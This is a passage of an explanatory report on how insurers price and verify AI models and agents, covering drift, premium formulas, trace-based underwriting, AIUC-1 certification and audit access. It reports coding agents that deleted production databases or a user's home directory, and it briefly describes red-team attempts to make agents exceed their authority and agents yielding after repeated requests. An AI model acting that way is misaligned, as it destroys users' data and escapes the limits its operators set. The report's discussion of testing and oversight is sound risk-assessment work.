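Prosiegel distinguishes two causes of drift: covariate shift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. The growing share of hard cases in the earlier example is covariate shift. An insurer with good subset results can calculate its effect on the error rate in advance for any mix of cases. Concept drift is harder to price because the old test answers are no longer right.

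Munich Re had several small losses on a guarantee for a model that detected credit-card fraud, according to Bärnreuther. The model had learned to treat last-minute hotel bookings as a sign of fraud. When the COVID lockdowns came, many honest customers began booking at short notice. The model flagged more honest customers and missed more frauds, and the vendor couldn't retrain it quickly enough. The test data had probably been accurate when Munich Re set the price. In Bärnreuther's account, an insurer with thousands of frauds to examine can estimate today's price very well, and the uncertainty is about how the world will change.

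Munich Re deals with this by limiting its policies to one year and by assessing how fast the vendor can update its model. A fast update can greatly reduce the payout. Suppose the error rate in the example doubles from 1.5% to 3%, but the vendor notices and brings it back to 1.5% within a month. If the decisions are spread evenly over a year, the model makes about 13 extra errors, and the total of about 163 stays below the limit. If the repair takes six months, the total is about 225 and the payout is about EUR 2,500, a quarter of what it would be with no repair. Reviewing the vendor's monitoring may therefore affect the price more than running another thousand test cases.

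The insurer has to estimate the chance of drift from another source, most obviously its record of similar models it has already covered, which is a form of loss history. Even a good record would leave a wide range of estimates. If the error rate had doubled under 5 of 100 comparable policies, the true chance of drift could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%, and the drift part of the expected payout could be anywhere from about EUR 160 to EUR 1,130. Munich Re may have such a record, but it has not published one.

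Researchers on self-driving cars face a similar problem when a fleet enters a new city. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) combines credibility theory with a measure of how similar the operating conditions are, and tests the method by predicting results for a city left out of the data. Something like it might work for fraud detectors or inspection systems if insurers pooled their results. It would help less with events like the lockdowns, which had no close precedent.

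Pooling policies doesn't necessarily reduce drift risk either. Test uncertainty mostly averages out over many policies, because some models were lucky in testing and others unlucky. But a new type of fraud can hurt every fraud detector at once. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) simulated several such situations with real data in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, another study from Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler. They found that the errors of different models were substantially correlated, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training data or an underlying foundation model. Bärnreuther said that this is why Munich Re caps its total exposure to fraud models.

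The contract can also leave the policyholder with the risk from some kinds of change. MKIII, a startup that screens mortgage applicants for American lenders, has insurance against borrowers defaulting more often than its model predicts. Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?* that the policy covers only "excess errors" by the model, not defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or new regulation. Munich Re describes the cover as including data drift and shifts in borrowers' behaviour. A recession also changes borrowers' behaviour, so the price depends heavily on how the contract separates a model's mistake from a change in the economy.

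### Extending the method to generative AI

Generative models are harder to measure because they do many tasks, often with no single right answer. Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* proposes narrowing what is measured. The vendor must choose one task, restrict the topics and format of the inputs, and define exactly what counts as a hallucination or harmful content. It then tests the system on the whole range of permitted inputs, or on a representative sample, so that the insurer can count errors as it would for a fraud detector.

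Some vendors can do this. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives the example of a contract-review tool warranted to meet accuracy benchmarks. Armilla's liability policy for chatbots has used a similar trigger. In *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article reprinted by Armilla, the company says the policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Its chief executive said that Armilla assesses a model's "probability of degradation", which is the same quantity as the 5% in the worked example.

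Munich Re proposes estimating privacy risks by simulating many attacks and counting how many succeed. This gives the chance that an attack works, but the frequency of losses also depends on how many attackers try, which the simulation can't measure.

Many generative products run on another company's foundation model, which that company can update without the vendor's agreement. The white paper suggests that when an update makes performance worse, the insurer can pause the guarantee, change the threshold or change the fee. All three options protect the insurer from a bad estimate of drift, but they return some of the risk to the vendor just when that risk has increased. A buyer should check whether the guarantee it relies on can be paused.

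### When a test sample is enough, and what agents change

An insurer can base most of the price on a test sample when the model makes many similar decisions, the parties agree on the right answers, the loss from each error is limited, and the inputs stay stable. A model that detects faulty car parts may come close to meeting all four conditions. An AI customer service agent that can issue refunds meets some of them.

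An agent usually makes enough decisions for an insurer to estimate an error rate. It may handle 100,000 conversations a year, far more cases than most inspection systems handle. The difficulty is that the conversations differ, and one may involve a dozen steps, each of which depends on the last. An error rate measured on refund requests is a poor guide to the rate on cancellations or complaints. The insurer can treat each kind of task as a separate group, but this requires more data, as Priye and colleagues describe.

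A company can check a refund against its written policy, but many of an agent's other choices have no agreed right answer. For those, an insurer can use human performance as the standard. In Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, the insurer of a bank's property-valuation model pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. This standard works best where professionals usually agree, and an expert has to say what a human would have done in every disputed case.

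The limit on loss per error is the assumption that agents most clearly break. If the refund agent can pay out at most EUR 100 at a time, the worked example still applies. If it also had access to the customer database, one error in 1,000 might cost EUR 1 million while the rest still cost EUR 100. The average cost of an error would then rise to about EUR 1,100, eleven times as much, but a test that produced 30 errors would have only a 3% chance of including an expensive one. The insurer could restore the limit by paying a fixed EUR 100 per error, but the company would then bear the losses it most wanted to insure. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing that also accounts for the customer, the task and the agent's recorded actions, so that two errors with very different consequences don't get the same price.

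It is also hard to keep an agent's inputs stable. Even if the agent itself doesn't change, customers learn what it will agree to, and some will try to exploit it. The agent also affects its own inputs, since a confusing answer early in a conversation changes what the customer says next. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021), an academic paper on pricing insurance for yes-or-no classifiers, assumes that conditions stay the same during the contract and leaves sequences of decisions and generative AI to future work.

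A company can design an agent to meet more of these conditions. It can cap each refund, limit the agent to a few tasks, keep the same model version for the length of the policy and have staff check a random sample of decisions. An insurer could then price a guarantee on that agent much as it would price one on a fraud detector. But the restrictions would remove some of the flexibility that made the company want an agent.

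## How is liability cover for an AI agent priced from tests and logs?

A liability insurer needs more than an error rate, because it pays for the harm that errors do to other people. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that starts from test results and then adjusts for other features of the risk:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

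Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. The next three factors raise or lower the price, and the division adds the insurer's profit. The formula is schematic. The paper gives no values for the factors, and an insurer would still have to add commissions, taxes and claims-handling costs.

Four of the paper's 37 authors, including Trout, work for AIUC. The others come mostly from insurers, brokers, AI developers, universities and research groups, and according to the paper, they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

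### The terms of the formula

Insurers can estimate severity largely from ordinary claims. Red teaming, a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail, adds information about the largest losses. If testers can get an agent to export the customer database, the price has to reflect that risk, though it is less clear how much a failed attack should lower the price.

Underwriters estimate the probability of a failure per unit of use from performance evaluations. Testers might run an agent through several thousand simulated conversations like those it will handle, then count the failures of each kind. Trout and colleagues compare the result to an actuarial table built from simulations instead of past claims. They consider benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, too general for pricing a particular deployment.

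Exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. The paper proposes measuring it by the number of requests sent to the model or the volume of text processed, much as devices in commercial vehicles record how people drive them. Pricing by usage would stop light users from subsidising heavy ones.

The system specification covers features that probably affect risk, even if nobody can say by how much, such as whether the agent carries out decisions or only recommends them. It also covers safeguards, such as defences against hidden instructions. Some of these defences separate the agent's orders from untrusted material by design, while others try to recognise attacks and can miss new ones. Trout and colleagues want the price to reflect this difference, and point out that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security.

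This term could count the same safeguard twice. If the agent was tested with its filters on, the measured failure rate already includes their effect, and a further discount would underprice the policy. An underwriter can avoid this by giving credit only for safeguards that were absent from the test or that the test could not exercise.

The sector factor raises the price in sectors where the same mistake has worse consequences. An agent in financial services can cause regulatory action and market losses that an agent managing a shop's inventory can't. The severity term may already include some of this difference. The accumulation loading covers the risk that one cause leads to losses for many policyholders at once, and the paper treats it as the most uncertain term.

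### Why use test scores instead of industry claims?

Trout and colleagues give two reasons for pricing cover from tests instead of industry claims. Tests apply to the specific system being insured and to its current version, while a table of industry claims averages over many different agents and describes older versions.

Test results also go out of date. A test in January provides little evidence about a model that the vendor installs in June, so the paper recommends frequent retesting, for example every quarter.

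AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani described red teaming and evaluations as a source of "synthetic data" that insurers can put straight into their pricing models. He said this in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, whose host has invested in AIUC. The claim overstates what red teaming can provide, because its testers choose the inputs most likely to cause trouble. A 3% success rate for their attacks doesn't mean that the agent fails in 3% of ordinary conversations. Trout and colleagues use performance evaluations to estimate frequency and red teaming to estimate severity.

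Even a realistic evaluation counts failures rather than the losses in a claims table, which someone noticed, pursued and got paid for. CSIS argues that all pricing requires data on the frequency and severity of losses, and proposes a federal incident database to supply it. Trout and colleagues also want shared incident data, but they present evaluations as a stopgap until claims tables mature. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether insurers can sell much cover in the meantime.

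### A worked premium

A hypothetical example shows how much of a price comes from the test. A consumer lender's service agent handles 100,000 conversations a year. In a test of 2,000 simulated conversations, it makes 10 serious mistakes, such as misquoting a repayment or revealing another customer's balance. At that rate of 0.5%, it would make 500 serious mistakes a year.

The underwriter assumes that one serious mistake in 5,000 leads to a paid claim, which gives 0.1 claims a year. At an average cost of $60,000, the expected loss is $6,000. The underwriter then applies three factors: 0.9 because staff have begun approving changes to repayment plans since the test, 1.2 because lending is a regulated business, and 1.25 because the agent runs on a widely used foundation model. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is:

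$6,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.25 ÷ 0.9 = $9,000

| Input | Value | Basis | Effect of other plausible values on the premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistakes per conversation | 0.5% | Measured in the test | $4,300 to $16,500 across the test's 95% range |
| Conversations per year | 100,000 | Measured last year, projected for the next | $18,000 if use doubles |
| Mistakes that lead to a paid claim | 1 in 5,000 | Judged | $900 at 1 in 50,000, $45,000 at 1 in 1,000 |
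| Average cost of a claim | $60,000 | Judged from ordinary claims | $12,700 if one claim in 200 costs $5 million |
| Three factors combined | 1.35 | Judged | $6,700 without them |

If commissions, taxes, overheads and profit together took 35% of the premium, as in the earlier examples, the price would be about $12,500.

The share of mistakes that become claims matters most, but the formula has no separate term for it. A test ten times as large with the same failure rate would narrow only the first range, to between $7,300 and $10,900. The lender's operating logs might help more, because they could show how many mistakes staff corrected the same day and how many led to a complaint, although they could not show what a court would award.

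### Pricing from what the agent did

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, by Binyan Xu and three colleagues at universities in Hong Kong and Hangzhou, relies on such logs for a method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages and tool calls during a task. Each insured unit consists of one customer, one task and the trace of that task, within a role that has fixed work and limited permissions.

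The paper uses this unit because the same action can have very different consequences. Overwriting a database is harmless in a test environment but could be ruinous at a bank. The paper therefore gives each type of customer a typical value of assets at risk, from $2,000 for a customer whose agent only reads data to $250,000 for a financial business.

The method first scores each action:

Action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of (reach, uncertainty, timing, attribution)

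Irreversibility ranges from 0 to 1. It is 0 for reading a file, 0.1 for editing a file whose old versions are saved, 0.8 for sending an email, and 1 for a permanent deletion. The rest of the score is multiplied by irreversibility, so an action that changes nothing always scores zero. Reach is how many files, records or people the action affects. Uncertainty is how unsure the agent's choice was, timing is where the action comes in the task, and attribution is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss. The weights depend on the field, with attribution making up half the total in finance and reach weighted most heavily in coding.

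The score for the whole trace is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average for the worst fifth of actions, so that one dangerous step doesn't disappear among many harmless ones. An S-shaped (logistic) curve turns this score into a probability of failure. The researchers then calculate:

Expected claim = probability of failure × attribution × insurer's share × average payout after the deductible and limit

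Premium = (1 + margin) × expected claim + tail loading × average claim in the worst 5% of cases

The tail loading pays for the capital an insurer needs for bad years. In a simulation with a loading of 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of runs. With a loading of 1.0, the figure was 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. The simulation assumes no outside capital or reinsurance, so a real insurer would not necessarily fail as often. But it does show that better information about each agent can't make up for charging too little for extreme losses.

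### An example with ten actions

In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent repairs a date-reading program, then runs a migration that overwrites live customer records. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check something, and these score zero. The repair scores 0.081. The migration scores 0.621, partly because the agent didn't try it on a copy first.

The estimated probability of failure rises from 4.7% to 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. A 5% margin, a tail loading of 0.3 and a $50 administration charge bring the premium to $12,324.

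Few customers would pay $12,324 to insure one migration when, as the paper assumes, an engineer can review it for $80. The calculation is more useful as a warning. Under the paper's rule, the system raises an alert if the probability of failure exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to reverse. In this example, the alert comes at the migration, before the agent has changed any records.

The alert sounds only because the example uses the single worst action. The method averages the worst fifth of actions, which means the worst two in a trace of ten. With those two, the probability would be about 13% and the expected loss about $3,800, and the alert would not sound.

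*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a smaller unit of pricing, the individual action. Before the agent carries out an action with outside effects, the system prices it relative to a safe default agreed in the contract. The price comes out of a fixed reserve. If the remaining reserve can't cover an action, the system substitutes a safer one, escalates the decision or records that it could not proceed. This caps the total risk the agent can take, as long as the prices are right.

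### How much of the pricing gain comes from the simulator?

Xu's main experiment used five simulated portfolios of 5,000 tasks each. A flat price for everyone missed the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from traces cut that error by about 97%, to $569.

Much of that improvement follows from how the simulator works. For each task, it draws a true probability of failure, then generates the features of the trace by adding a little random noise to that probability. The pricing method uses these features to estimate the probability closely. The simulated agents' logs therefore contain clear signs of likely failure, but the experiment can't show whether real agents' logs do too.

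The flat price is also an easy standard to beat. The paper assumes an average loss of $501,000 when a financial task fails and a 15% chance of failure, or about $75,200 per task. The same calculation gives $2,900 for coding, $1,300 for web and support work and $300 for documents. The average of the four is $19,900. Charging everyone that amount overcharges the three cheaper kinds by between $17,000 and $19,600 and undercharges financial tasks by about $55,000. These differences match the cross-subsidies the paper reports as a finding, and an insurer could remove them by asking what kind of work the agent does, without reading any traces. A fairer standard is a price that reflects the customer and the task. The paper tests one and reports that it helps, but its headline figure uses the flat price.

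The trace price is also based on what the agent did during the task, but an insurer selling an annual policy has to set its price before any of the tasks begin.

### What the real traces add

The researchers also used real runs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding-agent traces, but the losses were not real. The researchers used fixed rules to assign each run a type of customer, a value at risk and a cost of failure, and the pricing method uses the same rules. When they left out one type of customer and predicted its losses from the others, the error was 69% to 99.6% lower than with a flat price. This shows that the rules carry over from one type of customer to another, but the dollar amounts could not be checked because no real claims were available.

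An expert auditor accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which tends to produce more agreement than labeling the traces from scratch. The expert rated the reasoning behind the loss as fully sound in 53.7% of cases and partly sound in the rest. The paper acknowledges that the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses.

The most independent test measured how well the traces could predict which of 5,000 coding runs would fail. It used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers' model scored 0.637, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls scored 0.676. The researchers prefer their own model because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it gave a trace a high score. Giving up some predictive power for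 that is reasonable in insurance, but both models are weak predictors.

The combined trace score used in the premium formula does worse still, with an AUC of 0.548 on its own. Fitting the S-shaped curve can't raise the AUC, because it changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the traces. The model that reached 0.637 must therefore use more information from the trace. In customer service, the relationship between the score and failure can reverse, since an agent may fail by doing too little when a policy stops it from acting. An insurer would therefore have to fit the curve separately for each kind of work.

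On 1,000 real coding traces, sending 18.8% of tasks to a human reviewer, chosen by expected loss, would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by an estimated 72%, from about $11,000 to $3,069. A simple rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action would intervene in 25.7% of tasks and leave an average of $5,018. Nobody reviewed these tasks and reran them, so each saving is the estimated loss multiplied by an assumed effect of review. The comparison suggests that choosing tasks by expected loss is more efficient than stopping every action of these types, but the 72% depends on how many mistakes a real reviewer would catch.

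### Logs exist only once the agent is working

A company that wants cover before it launches an agent has no traces from real operation, so the insurer has to rely on tests at first. A performance evaluation can also produce traces, but its simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

Once the agent is running, logs accumulate much faster than claims. The hypothetical lender's agent would produce 100,000 traces a year and, the underwriter estimates, one claim in ten years. Xu's group suggests using completed traces to set later prices, and the trace in progress only to decide whether to stop the agent. The paper also describes a price that rises or falls during a task according to a rule agreed beforehand. A customer could try to avoid a higher price by stopping the agent just before an expensive step and restarting it, so the contract would base the charge on the risk level at the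 time of the alert.

Old traces become less useful when the model changes, and the paper recommends new underwriting after a major upgrade. Even when the model stays the same, an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, as Harbor warned in its launch announcement, reported by Insurance Journal. Pricing each task separately would leave out this risk unless the insurer also allowed for the same error recurring across tasks.

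### Why the agent needs a defined role

The paper's main theorem concerns how many past tasks an insurer needs before pricing from traces reliably beats a flat price for the product. It assumes that the tasks are independent and come from the same population. Up to constants and logarithmic terms, the number is:

Tasks needed ≈ (largest loss)⁴ × (largest feature size)⁴ × number of features ÷ (gain from trace information)²

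The gain is how much an insurer with unlimited data would reduce its squared pricing error by using customers and traces. An insurer needs about twice as many tasks if the number of features doubles, and four times as many if the gain is half as large.

A defined role limits the number of features. If the agent can use only certain tools on one kind of work, and each task has a maximum length, the number of features is at most the number of things recorded at each step times the maximum number of steps. There is no such limit for an agent that may do any work, with any tool, for any length of time, so the theorem doesn't give a number of past tasks that would be enough. The paper concludes that an insurer can price a general-purpose agent only in a particular role, such as translation or compliance review. It also excludes agents that improve themselves or set new goals while working.

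The theorem gives an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so it doesn't prove that pricing without a role is impossible. A model could compress a varied trace into a few hundred numbers and predict losses from those. The paper acknowledges this but adds the practical argument that a claims adjuster couldn't check why such a model put a task in one risk group rather than another, and customers wouldn't know which activities their premium covered. That argument is more persuasive than the formula. The formula also measures data in tasks with known losses, and insurers have very few of those for any role.

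An agent with a narrow job title can still have a broad role. Several incidents the paper cites involved coding agents that deleted production databases or a user's entire home directory. These agents were doing coding work, but they had permission to run almost any command. A limit on what an agent can delete is therefore more useful to an underwriter than a description of its job.

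## What can an underwriter verify about an AI agent?

An underwriter can check a limit on what an agent can delete by reading the agent's permission settings or by asking a tester to try to make it delete a file. Few of the facts used to set a premium are as easy to check. Most of the evidence comes from the company seeking cover, the developer of the model it uses, or an auditor the company chose and paid.

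### Application forms

Underwriting usually starts with a form. Trout and colleagues list questions to ask about an agent, such as whether it deals with customers, how open-ended its work is and whether it works with other agents. They expect some of the most useful answers to be about people. An underwriter can ask who manages AI risk at the company and whether that person can explain the agent's main safeguards. The underwriter can also ask about the "rule of two", under which no agent should have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the power to communicate externally or make important internal changes. A risk manager who doesn't know which of the three the company's agent lacks probably hasn't restricted the agent.

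Policyholders often answer such questions incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and an annual form misses changes during the year. Underwriters may also be too easily reassured. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people, so the gap is only weak evidence of this.

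In cyber insurance, an insurer may dispute a claim if the policyholder misrepresented a security certificate or let it lapse. This gives applicants a reason to answer truthfully and keep their certificates current, but it doesn't help the underwriter estimate how often an AI agent will fail.

### Developers' test results

Companies that build foundation models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. An underwriter can use them to compare two models or learn about a known weakness. But a system card covers only the model. In July 2026, AIUC commented on draft guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* argues that system cards can't show whether an agent is properly set up and controlled where it is deployed. If a bank's agent can send payments of any size,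 the danger comes from the bank's settings, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

Readers of a system card also have to trust the developer's choice of what to include. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether its results apply elsewhere. Outsiders also usually can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

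The applicant's own tests are closer to what the underwriter needs, because they can cover the whole agent with its instructions and tools. An underwriter can ask for the test cases and have someone else rerun a sample of them. If the results match, the applicant probably reported them honestly. But the applicant chose the cases. If it tested a refund agent only with polite customers who had their receipts, the failure rate could be accurate for those cases but far lower than the rate in actual use.

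### What AIUC-1 requires

A certificate adds an outsider's judgement. AIUC-1, the standard behind the ElevenLabs policy, is the one that its authors designed most directly for insuring agents. The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data; keep one customer's data from reaching another |
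| Security | 10 | Test resistance to attack; stop the agent from exceeding its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Test before deployment; prevent harmful or out-of-scope answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent hallucinations; restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Log the agent's activity; name someone to approve each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm |

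Each requirement contains one or more controls, the specific measures a company takes to meet it. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article by Limebear published by ElevenLabs, reports 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Which controls apply depends on what the agent can do, so a voice agent has to meet requirements that a text agent doesn't.

Some of the measures that AIUC makes optional would matter a great deal to an insurer. They include a system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, a way for users to pause or redirect the agent, and human approval of sensitive actions. Two companies' agents can therefore hold the same certificate even if only one company has a person check large payments. An underwriter needs to know which controls each company selected.

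AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company first produces evidence that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have a limit, and that the system records every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, reach restricted data or take decisions outside its role. The final report lists the pass criteria, the problems found, the repairs and the remaining risk. An underwriter can confirm the transaction limit in the settings. The attacks provide weaker evidence, since they show only that the agent resisted the methods the tester tried.

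### What does an agent have to score to pass?

Trout and colleagues describe AIUC-1 as performance-based, meaning certification depends on meeting benchmarks in standard tests. They compare this to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. They say the other three standards they examine are not performance-based, because those standards require or recommend tests without setting a score to meet.

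The requirements and controls that AIUC submitted to the Financial Stability Board contain no maximum failure rate for any test. The requirement on hallucinations calls for qualified outside testers, an assessment at least every quarter, and records of the results and repairs, but it does not specify how many hallucinations would fail an agent. The closest thing to a numerical threshold is in the rules on change, which give a 10% shift in test performance as an example of something that needs approval.

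An outside underwriter can't convert "certified" into a probability of failure, even though AIUC may well apply numerical thresholds when it certifies an agent. The consumer lender in the earlier example would pay a premium of $9,000 at a serious-error rate of 0.5% and $36,000 at 2%, so the underwriter needs the test report as well as the certificate. Limebear writes that certified companies receive a full report and that the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk.

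### The tests and the auditors

Six of the requirements concern outside testing at least once a quarter. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks defined by the customer, hallucinations and tool calls. For ElevenLabs, this meant 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if AIUC spread them evenly. According to ElevenLabs, the scenarios imitate documented AI failures, so they are relevant to familiar losses but less likely to reveal kinds of failure that nobody has reported. ElevenLabs announced that the tests confirmed its agents were robust, but it did not publish how many tests the agents failed.

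The tests also can't have covered each of the three million agents on the ElevenLabs platform, which customers give their own instructions and connect to their own systems. ElevenLabs estimates that an agent built on its platform starts with up to 75% of the certification requirements met, so at least a quarter depends on the customer. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it obtained a separate certificate for its agent in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours setting up the tests. With so little time and work required, an insurer could reasonably ask for a certificate for each important agent. Because the setup was so short, the insurer would also have reason to check how closely the tests matched the agent's actual work.

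Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the steps from the perspective of Schellman, an audit firm. The company seeking certification first decides which agents to include. AIUC helps it find and fix gaps, then tests the repaired system in production. An auditor then reviews all the evidence. Because the tests come after the repairs, their results should describe the agent that the insurer will cover, as long as the repairs stay in place.

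Auditors must examine production code, configuration and logs, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Their report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Schellman (2026) became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. Sensiba names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as others, and BSI offers an audit of the operational controls (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and arranges the insurance, which creates conflicts of interest.

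In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes that the vendor chooses which agent, tools and data flows the certificate covers. A vendor could certify its simplest agent and let buyers assume that the certificate covers its other agents too. Zeltser also warns that a company can meet some requirements with documents alone. The two requirements in the society domain, for example, rely mainly on the foundation model developer's own test results. An underwriter who treats the certificate as independent evidence on those points would again be relying on the developer's system card.

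An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the certificate stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months, and an auditor reviews all the controls again each year. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### How four standards treat hallucination

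An applicant may hold a different certificate, or follow a framework that doesn't issue one. An underwriter learns much more from some of these than from others, even about a problem as common as hallucination. Trout and colleagues compared the published texts of four standards on this point, including AIUC's own.

| Standard | What it requires or recommends on hallucination | What an underwriter can infer |
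|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | No mention; companies must define and document how they check their AI systems | The company has a checking process |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Names the risk and recommends ways to measure and reduce it | Nothing without further evidence, since use is voluntary and there is no certificate |
| STAR for AI | No specific control; a general one covers invalid outputs | The company has some means of checking outputs |
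| AIUC-1 | Specific safeguards and quarterly outside tests | The agent passed a test, although the pass mark is not in the standard's text |

ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. It sets no maximum hallucination rate, so a company could in principle measure a high rate, document it, decide to accept it and keep its certificate. The certificate is still useful evidence about management, because a company with a working process for checking its systems is more likely to notice when an agent deteriorates.

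NIST, the American standards agency, covers hallucination, which it calls "confabulation," in the generative AI supplement to its framework. An applicant that claims to follow the framework may have measured hallucination carefully or may only have read the document. But the framework could affect the cost of claims. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look to it, more than to ISO 42001, when they decide whether a company took reasonable care. An applicant with records of following its recommendations may therefore be easier to defend.

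STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, and focuses on cybersecurity. The group's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* gives auditors procedures for checking its detailed technical controls in AI applications. An underwriter could learn a lot from this about whether an attacker could reach an agent's data, but much less about how often the agent makes up information, such as a refund policy.

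AIUC-1 has the most specific rules. It calls for measures such as fact-checking, citations and warnings on uncertain answers. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces part of the standard, lists outside testing as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, while ISO 42001 will probably change about every five years. Frequent revision keeps the tests up to date but makes results harder to compare. If an agent's failure rate rises from one quarter to the next, the underwriter has to find out whether the agent got worse or the test got harder.

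### What a tester can conclude from each level of access

The value of an independent test depends on how much access the tester has to the system. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes the main levels of access. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to the system and observe the outputs. This can prove that a failure exists and show how often it occurs in the situations tested, but usually not why it happens.

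Internal access lets the tester examine the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its internal activity as it produces an answer. With this access, the tester can search for successful attacks much more efficiently, or retrain a copy of the model to reveal abilities it doesn't normally display. The tester can use documents, training data and conversations with staff to check other things, such as whether the test cases were in the training data and which results the developer left out. The paper concludes that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

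A company that rents its model can still let an underwriter inspect everything it built itself, including instructions, filters, tools and permissions. Suppose a tester makes 500 attempts to get a refund above EUR 100 and the agent refuses every time. The tester can't tell from the outside whether the payment software blocks larger refunds or the agent is only following an instruction. If the software enforces the limit, no message to the agent will get around it unless the software has a fault, but if the limit is only in the agent's instructions, the 501st attempt might succeed. An underwriter would get better evidence from a few minutes of reading the code than from another 500 attempts.

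Access to a working copy of the system also allows chaos testing, in which testers introduce faults on purpose. If several agents work together, testers might corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error or pass it on. Trout and colleagues also recommend testing agents in long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message. They suggest that insurers charge meaningfully lower premiums to companies that give testers deeper access.

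### Assurance levels for model developers

Access to the foundation model depends on its developer. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of frontier models (the most capable ones) still use public information and products. When developers grant more access, they usually negotiate a separate contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of these developers. Its lead author, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the auditing institute AVERI. AIUC helps fund AVERI, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and two AIUC employees are among the paper's authors.

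At Level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the developer and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At Level 2, auditors would see more confidential information, take fewer statements on trust and examine risks across the whole company. They might read governance records, interview staff and study how the developer trains its models. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site.

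Audits at Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Only at Level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the developer, so even the best audit available today leaves an insurer exposed to a developer that hides a serious problem. This matters most to an insurer that covers the developer. For a shop's customer-service agent, ordinary mistakes probably account for more of the expected loss, and an underwriter can measure those without the developer's help.

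Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole organisation because a sound component can be part of an unsafe system. A model may pass every test while the company lets too many employees change the model's safety settings. The same problem affects companies that deploy agents, so an underwriter who examines the agent but not the people who can change its permissions may insure a much riskier system than the one tested.

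### Operating logs

Logs are the only evidence of what the agent has done in real use. AIUC recommends recording inputs, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, the permissions used, human approvals and the consequences of each action. It advises against relying on the reasoning a model writes as it works, because this may not match the process that produced the action. If this reasoning mentions checking a customer's identity, the underwriter should look for a record of the check.

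An underwriter can use good logs to check claims on the application form. For example, if a company writes that an employee reviews every refund above EUR 100, the log should contain an approval for each one. But an employee who approved 40 refunds in a row, two seconds apart, probably isn't preventing many losses. The underwriter can also check how often staff overrule the agent, although a low rate may mean either that the agent is accurate or that staff have stopped paying attention.

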